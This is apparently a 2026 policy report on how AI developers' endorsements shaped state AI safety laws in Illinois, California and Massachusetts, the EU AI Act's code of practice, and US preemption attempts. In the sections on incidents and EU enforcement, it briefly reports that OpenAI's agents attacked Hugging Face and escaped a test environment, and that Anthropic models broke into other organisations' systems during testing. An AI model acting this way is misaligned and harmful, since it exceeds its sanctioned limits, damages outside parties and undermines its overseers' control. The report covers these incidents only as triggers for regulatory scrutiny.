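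There is no record of SB 3444, which proposed a liability shield, becoming law. SB 315, which passed, instead leaves existing legal duties and remedies intact, although it creates no new right for private citizens to sue. OpenAI's support was evidently not enough to get a liability shield into the law that passed. Anthropic's opposition may have helped to stop it, but legislators may also have been reluctant to excuse companies from responsibility for mass deaths.

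Lehane calls OpenAI's wider strategy "reverse federalism". Because Congress had not passed a national law, the company would encourage large states to enact matching laws until they amounted to a national standard. He told Politico he modelled the plan on data privacy, where the technology industry's lobbyists got states to pass nearly identical laws while Congress did nothing. Many privacy advocates thought those laws were too generous to companies, partly because they prevented people from suing over violations. Lehane said AI was different because OpenAI wanted relatively strong rules, which could help reverse growing public opposition to the technology.

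He also claimed particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors, whom he called "incredibly important". Calvin agrees that OpenAI influenced both laws, and says it weakened New York's largely by pressuring Hochul. Their accounts are similar even though Calvin is one of the lobbyist's main opponents, but both men have a reason to exaggerate, Lehane to look effective and Calvin to hold OpenAI responsible for the cuts. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one group had engineered his decisions. If Lehane is right, OpenAI had more influence over the 2025 laws than its public statements suggest, and much of that influence came without an endorsement.

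By July OpenAI had fully accepted the audits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed independent audits, safety frameworks and incident reports among the core elements that states should adopt. He also warned against "policy creep" and said that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI was treating the Illinois law as the furthest that states should go.

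### California's two audit laws

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither restores the annual audits that California had removed from SB 53.

California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI models and other systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee these organizations, which must have suitable expertise and use credible methods. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes them as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

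Together, the California and Illinois laws address the main weakness that critics found in the Illinois law. Illinois will require developers to hire an independent auditor but has few rules about how the auditor should do the work. California's SB 813 will set rules for who counts as a competent and independent auditor, though it won't require developers to hire one. It takes effect in January 2027, a year before the Illinois audits begin. If the California system works, Illinois developers could choose auditors who had already met California's standards, and TechNet's complaint about the lack of standards would be much weaker.

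The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813, and several AI safety groups supported it. Technology trade associations opposed it, as they had in Illinois. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in a press release that the bill carried out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert panel. Because the system was voluntary, it let Newsom adopt part of the panel's advice, which SB 53 had left out, without imposing a new cost on any company.

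Anthropic reportedly endorsed both bills in August, while OpenAI reportedly waited until the day Newsom signed them. OpenAI's announcement therefore can't have affected the bills' text or the legislature's votes. OpenAI's support could have influenced Newsom only if he was still undecided that day or if the company had told him its position earlier.

Anthropic supported SB 813 early enough to affect the final votes and Newsom's decision, but seven months after the bill first passed the Senate. That vote was 31–7 on 27 January, according to FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The bill needed only 21 votes. The timing doesn't show whether Anthropic's support helped the bill through the Assembly or reassured Newsom. Because SB 813 forces no developer to do anything, it also called for less reassurance than SB 53 had.

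The companies' consent will matter more now that SB 813 is law, because developers can decline to use a verification organisation. If most decline, the new system will have little effect, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's endorsements would matter less than a decision by either company to submit its models for assessment.

### The Massachusetts proposal

The Massachusetts Senate went further than Illinois or California. On 23 July 2026 it passed an economic development package that included safety rules for large AI developers. The Senate's version would require outside evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of a developer's models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

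| Measure | Is an outside check compulsory? | What the outsider examines | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | Whether the company follows the law and its own framework | Every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | AI systems, including whether they exceed the legal minimum | When a company chooses |
| California AB 1405 | No | Nothing directly, as the law registers auditors | Not applicable |
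| Massachusetts proposal | Yes, for large developers | Catastrophic risks from the models themselves | Every four months |

The change in what outsiders examine matters more than the change in how often they examine it. Under the Massachusetts proposal, an evaluator could conclude that a model was dangerous even if its developer had kept every promise in its safety framework. Wisor said he wanted this further step after Illinois.

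An earlier draft of the Massachusetts bill only set up a commission to consider whether developers should hire third-party auditors, according to the state Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Senators apparently replaced this study with a mandate during a two-day debate, when they also made many additions that raised the package's authorised spending from about $325 million to $575 million. It isn't publicly known who proposed the mandate or whether Anthropic was involved.

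Anthropic and AI safety groups support the Massachusetts proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI wrote to legislators on 18 and 19 August asking them to copy Illinois instead, the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks reported. This position is consistent with Lehane's July article, although his objection to states conducting technical reviews only partly applies to the proposal, because private evaluators would conduct them.

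A conference committee, in which members of the two chambers negotiate a single text, will decide whether the requirement survives. The legislature's formal session used to end by 31 July, but new rules allow legislators to vote on such compromises later (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). No final agreement had been reported by early October. Senator Barry Finegold, who had led the package through the Senate, was still arguing at an event that states should adopt safeguards while they waited for federal rules (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). Anthropic's logo was on the backdrop, which suggests that the company was helping to publicise the argument as well as endorsing the bill.

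### Why a split is more informative

When OpenAI and Anthropic both endorse a bill, its passage is weak evidence about whether advocates needed their support. Advocates might have won anyway, the companies might have persuaded legislators, or the bill might have been so mild that nobody needed much persuasion. The outcome in Massachusetts could be more informative. If advocates need industry-wide consent, the committee will probably weaken the proposal until OpenAI and Google can accept it, most likely by copying Illinois. If they need only one friendly developer, or none, the evaluations every four months could stay in the proposal.

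If the evaluations survive, that would show that OpenAI and Google cannot block a state law even when they oppose it openly. It would not show that Anthropic's support was necessary, because the same legislators might have insisted on the evaluations without it. A similar bill that every large developer opposed would test that better. If the committee drops the evaluations, Anthropic's endorsement was not enough to save them, although legislators might have given them up because of an unrelated part of the package.

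The Massachusetts package also covers housing, scientific research and electric scooters, and few legislators would reject all of that because of one AI provision. A large final majority would therefore be weak evidence of support for the evaluations. The committee's changes to the AI section, and any explanation from its members, will be better evidence.

### Incidents, a resignation and uniform rules

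The most alarming AI incident of the summer, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, happened too late to explain the Illinois law. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July, several days after Pritzker had signed SB 315. SB 813 had also passed the California Senate before the attack.

Illinois legislators were responding to earlier warnings. Wisor testified that three leading developers had reported that their own models could give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. At the signing, Didech mentioned a cyberattack on a water utility that involved AI, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly. Such warnings made it harder to argue that developers' own reports were enough. Speaking for Anthropic, Fernandez told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting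 are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

The timing makes it plausible that the Hugging Face attack influenced the Massachusetts bill, but no senator's account confirms this. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, a week before the Senate vote and around the time senators were strengthening the bill. PYMNTS mentions the attack as background to the proposal. The attack would have strengthened the case for examining what models can do as well as whether companies have followed their procedures.

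Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's public resignation probably mattered less. NDTV reported that he left in early September and warned that AI could kill all humans. By then, California's legislature had finished voting and the Massachusetts package was in conference. His resignation could have influenced Newsom's final decision or the Massachusetts negotiators, but it came too late to affect how any of these measures got that far.

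A wish for uniform rules best explains why OpenAI endorsed a third state law modelled on the first two and told Massachusetts to copy Illinois. The states have a common model to follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus across state laws and bills, including one in Michigan, on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

A desire for uniformity doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted the audits, since leaving them out would have matched the earlier laws more closely. Kudon complained that the audits broke with the aim of having three states follow the same framework. Perhaps OpenAI thought that Illinois would adopt them anyway, or that a third similar law was worth accepting them. Either way, a company that wants matching laws has an incentive to accept a modest addition and then defend it as the new standard. Advocates can exploit this by winning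 one improvement in a sympathetic state and asking the next state to use that law as its starting point.

### Whether companies endorse what suits them

Anthropic's case for SB 53 fits the sceptics' common claim that companies endorse rules they already follow, but the claim is only partly true of SB 315. No state had previously required an annual compliance audit, so the companies were accepting a new cost and the risk of failing publicly. However, the auditor checks them mainly against promises they have written themselves, and they can write those promises with the audit in mind.

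Companies may also endorse rules because they burden rivals. NetChoice made this argument about startups, but the revenue threshold exempts most of them. The audits apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors. Anthropic could still gain an advantage if its safety procedures were more developed than theirs, and Fernandez did praise SB 315 for setting a baseline that "every leading AI developer is expected to meet". Frequent outside evaluations could also embarrass OpenAI more than Anthropic after the Hugging Face attack. No one has published estimates of what each company would pay, so it is impossible to say how far either motive explains Anthropic's position.

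OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts evaluations, which they should have welcomed if large companies generally used safety rules to hold back smaller ones. Anthropic's rejection of SB 3444 is also hard to explain as simple self-interest, since the bill's liability shield would have protected Anthropic too. However, a company that considers itself more careful than its rivals has less to gain from a shield that covers everyone.

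OpenAI's choices are easier to explain. It backed SB 3444, which limited liability, then supported a standard it expected several states to adopt, and resisted a proposal that went further. Its endorsement therefore helps advocates more in spreading rules that one state has already adopted than in winning stricter ones.

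## The EU code of practice: what the law required and what signatures added

The EU's AI Act became law before any developer signed the code of practice. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has bound every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, whether or not the company supports it. The code, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary and sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused.

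The Act created the legal duties. By signing the code, most of the largest developers committed to a more detailed version of those duties, which made the Act easier to enforce. The signatures came too late to change the code's text, although the drafters may have softened it in the hope that developers would sign.

### What the Act requires of every developer

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini do. Under Article 53 of the Act, whose official text appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of such a model must:

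- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The first two duties don't apply to models that anyone may freely download, use and modify, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". This term covers the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. The Commission includes models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26.

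Article 55 places additional duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks (RGPD, *Article 55*). They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists a further duty to notify the Commission that such a model exists.

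Models already on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer models must comply from their release. A developer can therefore have different obligations for two models it sells at the same time.

Article 55 requires a developer to assess systemic risks but does not specify which dangers to test for, how often to test, or whether anyone outside the company should take part. The code's main purpose is to answer such questions.

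### Powers and fines since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking these rules, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

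The Commission may lack the staff to use these powers widely. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can help, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which also describes several new reporting channels. People who work with AI developers can report violations confidentially, and so can companies that build on another developer's model.

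A common code is more useful when the regulator has a small staff. If every developer chose its own way to comply, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to judge each method separately.

### How outside experts and companies drafted the code

Article 56 of the Act gave people outside the industry a claim to be heard. It says the AI Office must aim to ensure that codes take account of "all interested parties, including affected persons", as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In September 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. Many were academics, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the work on safety. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders.

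The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and revised each one after collecting comments. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), their principles for the first draft were that measures should be proportionate to the risk and that small companies should have simpler ways to comply. They also wanted the code to be clear but flexible enough to adapt as the technology changed. The final version appeared more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

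Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence in politics, complained in 2025 that this process favoured the companies that build models. Those companies could attend separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large meetings. The Commission said it held the workshops because the code was addressed mainly to model providers.

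The chairs had a fair reason to consult the developers, since they needed to know whether a proposed test was technically possible and often only the developers could tell them. But a company that explains why a test is impractical may also be arguing against a test it doesn't want. Other participants can't answer an argument they never hear, so the complaint was reasonable even if the chairs were entirely independent.

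Copyright holders as well as developers criticized the code. Kroet and Hess reported in *Meta won't sign EU's AI Code, but who will?* that copyright holders feared it would make violations of their rights more common, while large American companies claimed it would stifle innovation.

### What outsiders won and lost in the safety chapter

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the third applies only to the few whose models pose a systemic risk. Four of its provisions show mixed results for outside groups.

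Advocates of independent testing did well. The first draft called for independent experts to assess risks where appropriate, but left much of the detail open. The final text requires developers to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. A developer may skip the outside tests only if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any.

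This commitment goes beyond Article 55, which requires evaluations but doesn't say that outsiders must carry them out. It is also more than advocates had won in the United States by then, and it goes further than the Illinois compliance audits of 2026 because outsiders test the model itself. OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025 and a year later opposed a Massachusetts proposal for outside evaluations every four months. These positions are compatible because the European commitment has exceptions and sets no such timetable, but the signatures show that both companies can accept some outside testing of their models.

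Groups concerned with discrimination fared worse. The first draft included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks that developers could consider. The final text names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

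Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer could still identify discrimination as one of these, but it has more freedom to decide that the risk isn't systemic. The four named risks are closer to the concerns of AI safety groups than to those of civil rights groups, so the outcome for outsiders as a whole was mixed.

The final code also gives the public less information than the first draft would have. The first draft had developers publish their safety frameworks and model reports, apart from sensitive passages. Under the final text, they send these documents to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. SB 53 is stronger on this point, so accepting the code as compliance, as OpenAI asked California to do, would have weakened the bill.

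The code has stricter rules than California's law for reporting stolen models. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, to the AI Office within five days. This gives European officials the early warning that California gave up when it made theft reportable only after death or injury, although the public may never learn of the report.

None of these changes can be traced to a particular company's request, because most of the discussions were not public. The drafters had evidently moved towards some of the industry's wishes, but industry groups disagreed about the result. Stieffatre reported in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* that CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, still called the code "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and thought the copyright chapter had become worse. The Business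 Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, welcomed more flexibility and better protection for trade secrets.

### Who signed

When the Commission published the final code, none of the largest developers had publicly committed to it. A day later, Google, Meta and OpenAI were still studying the text. Later signatures therefore can't have influenced its wording, unless developers had privately promised to sign in return for changes.

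Everybody involved in the drafting knew that a voluntary code would be of little use if no major developer accepted it. CCIA Europe made the point openly after publication, warning that signatories would be "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories" without further improvements. The Commission did not reopen the text, and most of the companies signed it anyway. This suggests the drafters could have resisted at least some of the industry's earlier demands.

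OpenAI said in July that it would sign. Anthropic followed more enthusiastically, describing transparency, safety and accountability as values it had long championed. Google agreed on 30 July. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals but still risked slowing AI there, according to Kroet in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

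A day later xAI agreed to sign only the chapter on safety and security. It said the chapter promoted AI safety but other parts of the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It also called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

Meta had refused to sign on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The commitment to outside evaluators gives some basis to his complaint about scope, but his statement covered the whole code, and Meta may have cared more about copyright.

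The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies. The table shows where the five largest American developers stood then and on the September 2026 version of the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Developer | Position in July 2025 | Chapters signed by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreed to sign | All three |
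| Anthropic | Agreed to sign and praised the code | All three |
| Google | Agreed to sign, with reservations | All three |
| xAI | Agreed to sign one chapter | Safety and security |
| Meta | Refused | None |

Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI have also signed all three chapters. The main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed none. Their absence weakens the code as a common standard, because European companies can build products on Chinese models. The Act still applies to any Chinese company that offers its models in the EU.

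The number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's success. An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies that had signed the whole code. The September copy listed 21, with eight names removed and one added. None of the eight was a leading model developer, so the code's coverage of the frontier industry barely changed.

A company could also sign the code without liking the rules. Google and xAI criticised it as they agreed to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a company could decline, but it would then have to satisfy the same law by another route. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of support than Anthropic's endorsement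 of SB 53, which the company could have withheld without legal consequences.

### What a signature brings

A provider that signs the code can cite it when the Commission asks how it complies with Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission will focus on whether the provider keeps the code's commitments instead of examining a method the provider designed itself. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. There they can regularly discuss with the regulator what the commitments mean.

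A signature may also reduce a fine, because when the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account the commitments a company has made under a code. A reduction isn't guaranteed, and a company that signed a commitment and then ignored it would be unlikely to get one.

The code does not give signatories immunity. Under EU law, a company that follows a "harmonised standard", a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, enjoys a "presumption of conformity". This means that the authorities must assume the company complies unless they can show otherwise. The code offers no such presumption. For that reason, the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes the legal effect of codes as "limited".

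A company that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act uses the same phrase for the general duties in Article 53 and for the systemic-risk duties (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Meta has to do this for everything the code covers, and xAI only for transparency and copyright.

To show that its model can't help someone build a biological weapon, a company outside the code might design its own tests, explain why they are good enough, and give the Commission the results. A signatory has to run tests too, but it can rely on the code's description of good testing. The outsider has more freedom to choose its methods but is less certain that they will satisfy the Commission. Kroet and Hess also wrote that companies outside the code would face more inspections.

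Breaking the code is not an offence in itself. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act, refusing or misleading the Commission when it asks for information, ignoring a measure it has requested, or denying it access to a model. A signatory that skips a step in the code has broken the law only if it has also done one of these things. The Commission would probably treat the missed step as a sign that it had done so.

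Meta and xAI both acted as if the code's detailed commitments mattered. Gry Hasselbalch, a scholar who contributed to the EU's AI ethics guidelines, told Euronews that signing was "just a formality", since Meta would have to comply with the Act in any case. She was right about the legal duties, but if signing had changed nothing else, Meta would have had little reason to refuse and xAI would not have accepted only some of the code's chapters.

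### Whether the Commission could have imposed common rules

Article 56(9) of the Act gave the Commission a fallback. If a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged the code inadequate, the Commission could set common rules through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts to carry out an existing law.

The experts finished the code in July, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate on 1 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. This was one day before the deadline.

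The fallback does not address a code that is finished and adequate but that nobody signs. On a plain reading, the Commission could not have used it just because nobody had signed. Under Article 56(6), a code is adequate if it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, whether or not anyone signs it.

There is a counterargument, though it is a stretch. The same article requires the AI Office to regularly monitor whether codes achieve their objectives. If the objective is to help companies comply, a code that every company rejects has failed, and the AI Office might reassess it as inadequate. But this would make the quality of a text depend on who had agreed to it. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the Commission could still act on a finding of inadequacy made after August 2025. No court has had to decide either point.

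The amendments of July 2026 appear to have left the fallback in Article 56(9) in place, since their preamble doesn't list it among the powers they removed. They removed the Commission's separate power to approve a code by implementing act, because legislators thought a document with such limited legal effect didn't need formal approval.

Developers had less bargaining power while the code was being drafted than after it was finished. During drafting, they could not be sure that blocking the code would leave them better off, because the Commission might have replaced it with binding rules, so they had a reason to help finish an acceptable text. Once the text was finished, that threat was much weaker, because the Commission would have had to declare its own experts' work inadequate before it could impose binding rules.

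The Act would still have bound the companies if they had all refused to sign the code. Each would have had to prove compliance by its own method, and the Commission could still have used the code as a guide to what it expected. A boycott would mainly have made enforcement harder, because 36 people would have had to assess many methods against a standard that no company had accepted.

The Commission confirmed the code and published the list of signatories on the same day. By then it knew that most large developers had agreed, so its decision doesn't show whether it would have gone ahead if all of them had refused. Meta's refusal did not delay the code or change its text, so one large developer could not stop it alone.

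### Whether signing changed what companies did

If the code mattered only once developers had signed it, signatories would be expected to change their behaviour after signing, but Meta, which did not sign, would not. The public record gives limited support to this idea.

The five largest American developers had each published some kind of safety framework before the code was finished. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done so by May 2024, before drafting began. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, though xAI called its version a draft. Companies had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to write such frameworks, so the code can't be the reason they first appeared.

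The clearest change came at xAI. Outside researchers criticised the company for releasing its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without publishing a report on its safety tests. xAI had also missed its own deadline for completing the draft framework. On 20 August, three weeks after it agreed to sign the safety chapter, it published a revised framework and a report on Grok 4.

The order of events fits the view that the signature made a difference, but the legal duties for new models had begun on 2 August, and the criticism had been going on for weeks. Grok 4 was already on the market by then, so the Act gave xAI until 2027 to bring that model into line. This weakens the legal deadline as an explanation for the timing and somewhat strengthens the other two, but the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

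Meta kept its framework public after refusing to sign the code. From January 2026, California's SB 53 required published frameworks from Meta and the four developers that had signed at least part of the code, so any similarity between their frameworks after that date could be due to the California law. Comparing Meta with the signatories is therefore useful only for the period from August to December 2025, about five months, and few developers rewrite their frameworks that often.

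Public documents also omit much of what the code covers. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, which keeps them confidential. A signatory might have hired outside evaluators or improved its security because of the code without the public knowing. The AI Office could compare signatories' submissions with the answers Meta gives, but it has not published such a comparison.

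There is better evidence that the code affects companies that never signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU authorities, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects every provider either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If the AI Office applies the law this way, the code is the standard for all providers, and the provisions that outsiders won during the drafting influence what the Commission expects even of Meta and DeepSeek, which did not sign.

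This is one lawyer's account, and a non-signatory could argue in court that the Act requires less than the code does. Kaplan's complaint that the code exceeds the Act's scope looks like preparation for such a case. The Commission could answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accepted the same measures by signing, which makes it harder to call them unworkable. Some developers' signatures can therefore make the code more demanding for those that refused.

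The code would therefore have mattered even if no developer had signed it, because the duties applied regardless and the code gave the Commission a detailed interpretation of them. The signatures committed most of the largest developers directly, reduced the work of a small regulator, and provided evidence that the commitments were practical.

### The information requests of August 2026

In late August 2026, within a month of gaining new powers, the Commission used them to request information from more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Arab 48 reported that Chinese companies were among them (*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

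Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's report appeared on 26 August. The later one may reflect a public message that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted that weekend.

One set of requests covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations of models and how companies monitor a model after its release. The other covered copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, this second set went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

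On that account, the Commission chose which companies to ask about copyright based on what they had published and whether they had cooperated, not simply on whether they had signed. Mondaq also places all of the 30 or more companies in the copyright group, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier used that figure for both subjects together, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. His count is probably right.

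The Commission would not name the recipients. Regnier called the letters "simple requests for information" and said the dialogue with all the companies was continuing. A request doesn't mean a company has done anything wrong, but the Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August and sets out how the Commission must run such evaluations.

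The requests followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's disclosure that three of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. When reporters asked about these cases, Regnier said the Commission was in close contact with both companies and took the matter very seriously, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). He did not say whether either had received a formal request.

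### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

By mid-October the Commission had gone further and was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen had called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents, and the AI Office then asked the two companies for information, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

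The first two developers publicly named in an inquiry, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the whole code, although observers in July 2025 had expected signatories to face less scrutiny. Virkkunen also mentioned incidents involving Meta, which had refused to sign, but Meta was not named as a target. This is only slight evidence that signing brings no protection, because the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were unusually serious and any regulator would have had to respond to them. The Commission may also have questioned Meta without announcing it.

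The case raises a legal problem that the drafters of the code could not settle. The models were still in testing when the incidents happened, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

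The text partly supports the Commission. Article 55 refers to systemic risks that may come from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, and Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The companies could reply that Article 55 binds providers of models on the EU market and that an unreleased model is not yet on that market. Both readings are plausible, and the courts may have to choose between them.

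If the companies' reading of the Act prevailed, their signatures on the code probably wouldn't make up for the missing legal duty. The code contains commitments to report incidents and reduce risks, but it exists to show compliance with the Act, and the Commission can't fine a company for breaking the code where the Act doesn't apply. The Commission could still ask OpenAI and Anthropic why they had not kept a public promise. By mid-October it had not announced a fine against either company.

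## The federal attempts to override state AI laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to strike the moratorium from a budget bill.

Most large AI companies wanted some form of preemption, and Anthropic is the only frontier developer known to have opposed the moratorium. Its opposition probably made little difference, because the senator who did most to defeat the moratorium had objected before Anthropic's campaign became public and gave different reasons.

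### What the moratorium would have done

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. It was meant to give Congress time to write national rules while sparing companies from 50 sets of state rules. Congress normally puts a federal law in place of the state laws it overrides, as it did for trucking in 1994, but this proposal offered no replacement.

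The House version barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems. IAPP reported that late changes exempted laws with criminal penalties. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215–214, but the vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium, which was a small part of a large tax and spending package. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the package, said in June that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would otherwise have voted no.

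Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Budget reconciliation bills need only a simple majority, but the Byrd rule confines them to budgetary matters. To satisfy that rule, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding for AI and broadband would have to stop regulating AI. If they took the money and then broke the condition, they also risked losing their share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme.

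On paper, states could now avoid the moratorium by refusing the new money. Obsolete calculated that Montana's broadband allocation equalled 22% of its state budget and New York's only 0.3%, so the states most likely to regulate frontier developers had the least reason to accept the money. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, argued in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that states might not have a real choice, because the commerce secretary could withhold other broadband funds until a state accepted the new money.

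### Where the companies stood

In early 2025, the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI strategy, and several companies asked it to preempt state AI laws. The table combines those requests with the companies' later lobbying, and is based mostly on reporting by Obsolete.

| Company | Position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for preemption with a purely voluntary national framework |
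| Google | Asked for preemption with a single national framework; lobbied for the moratorium |
| Meta | Asked for preemption of state laws that conflicted with federal policy; lobbied for the moratorium and funded a group that advertised for it |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Did not ask for preemption in their comments; later lobbied for the moratorium |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Asked for a federal law overriding state limits on model development |
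| Anthropic | Did not mention preemption in its comments; lobbied against the moratorium |
| xAI | No position on record |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). An anonymous technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium had really come from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the bigger companies all wanted it but feared that openly asking for a blanket ban would look greedy.

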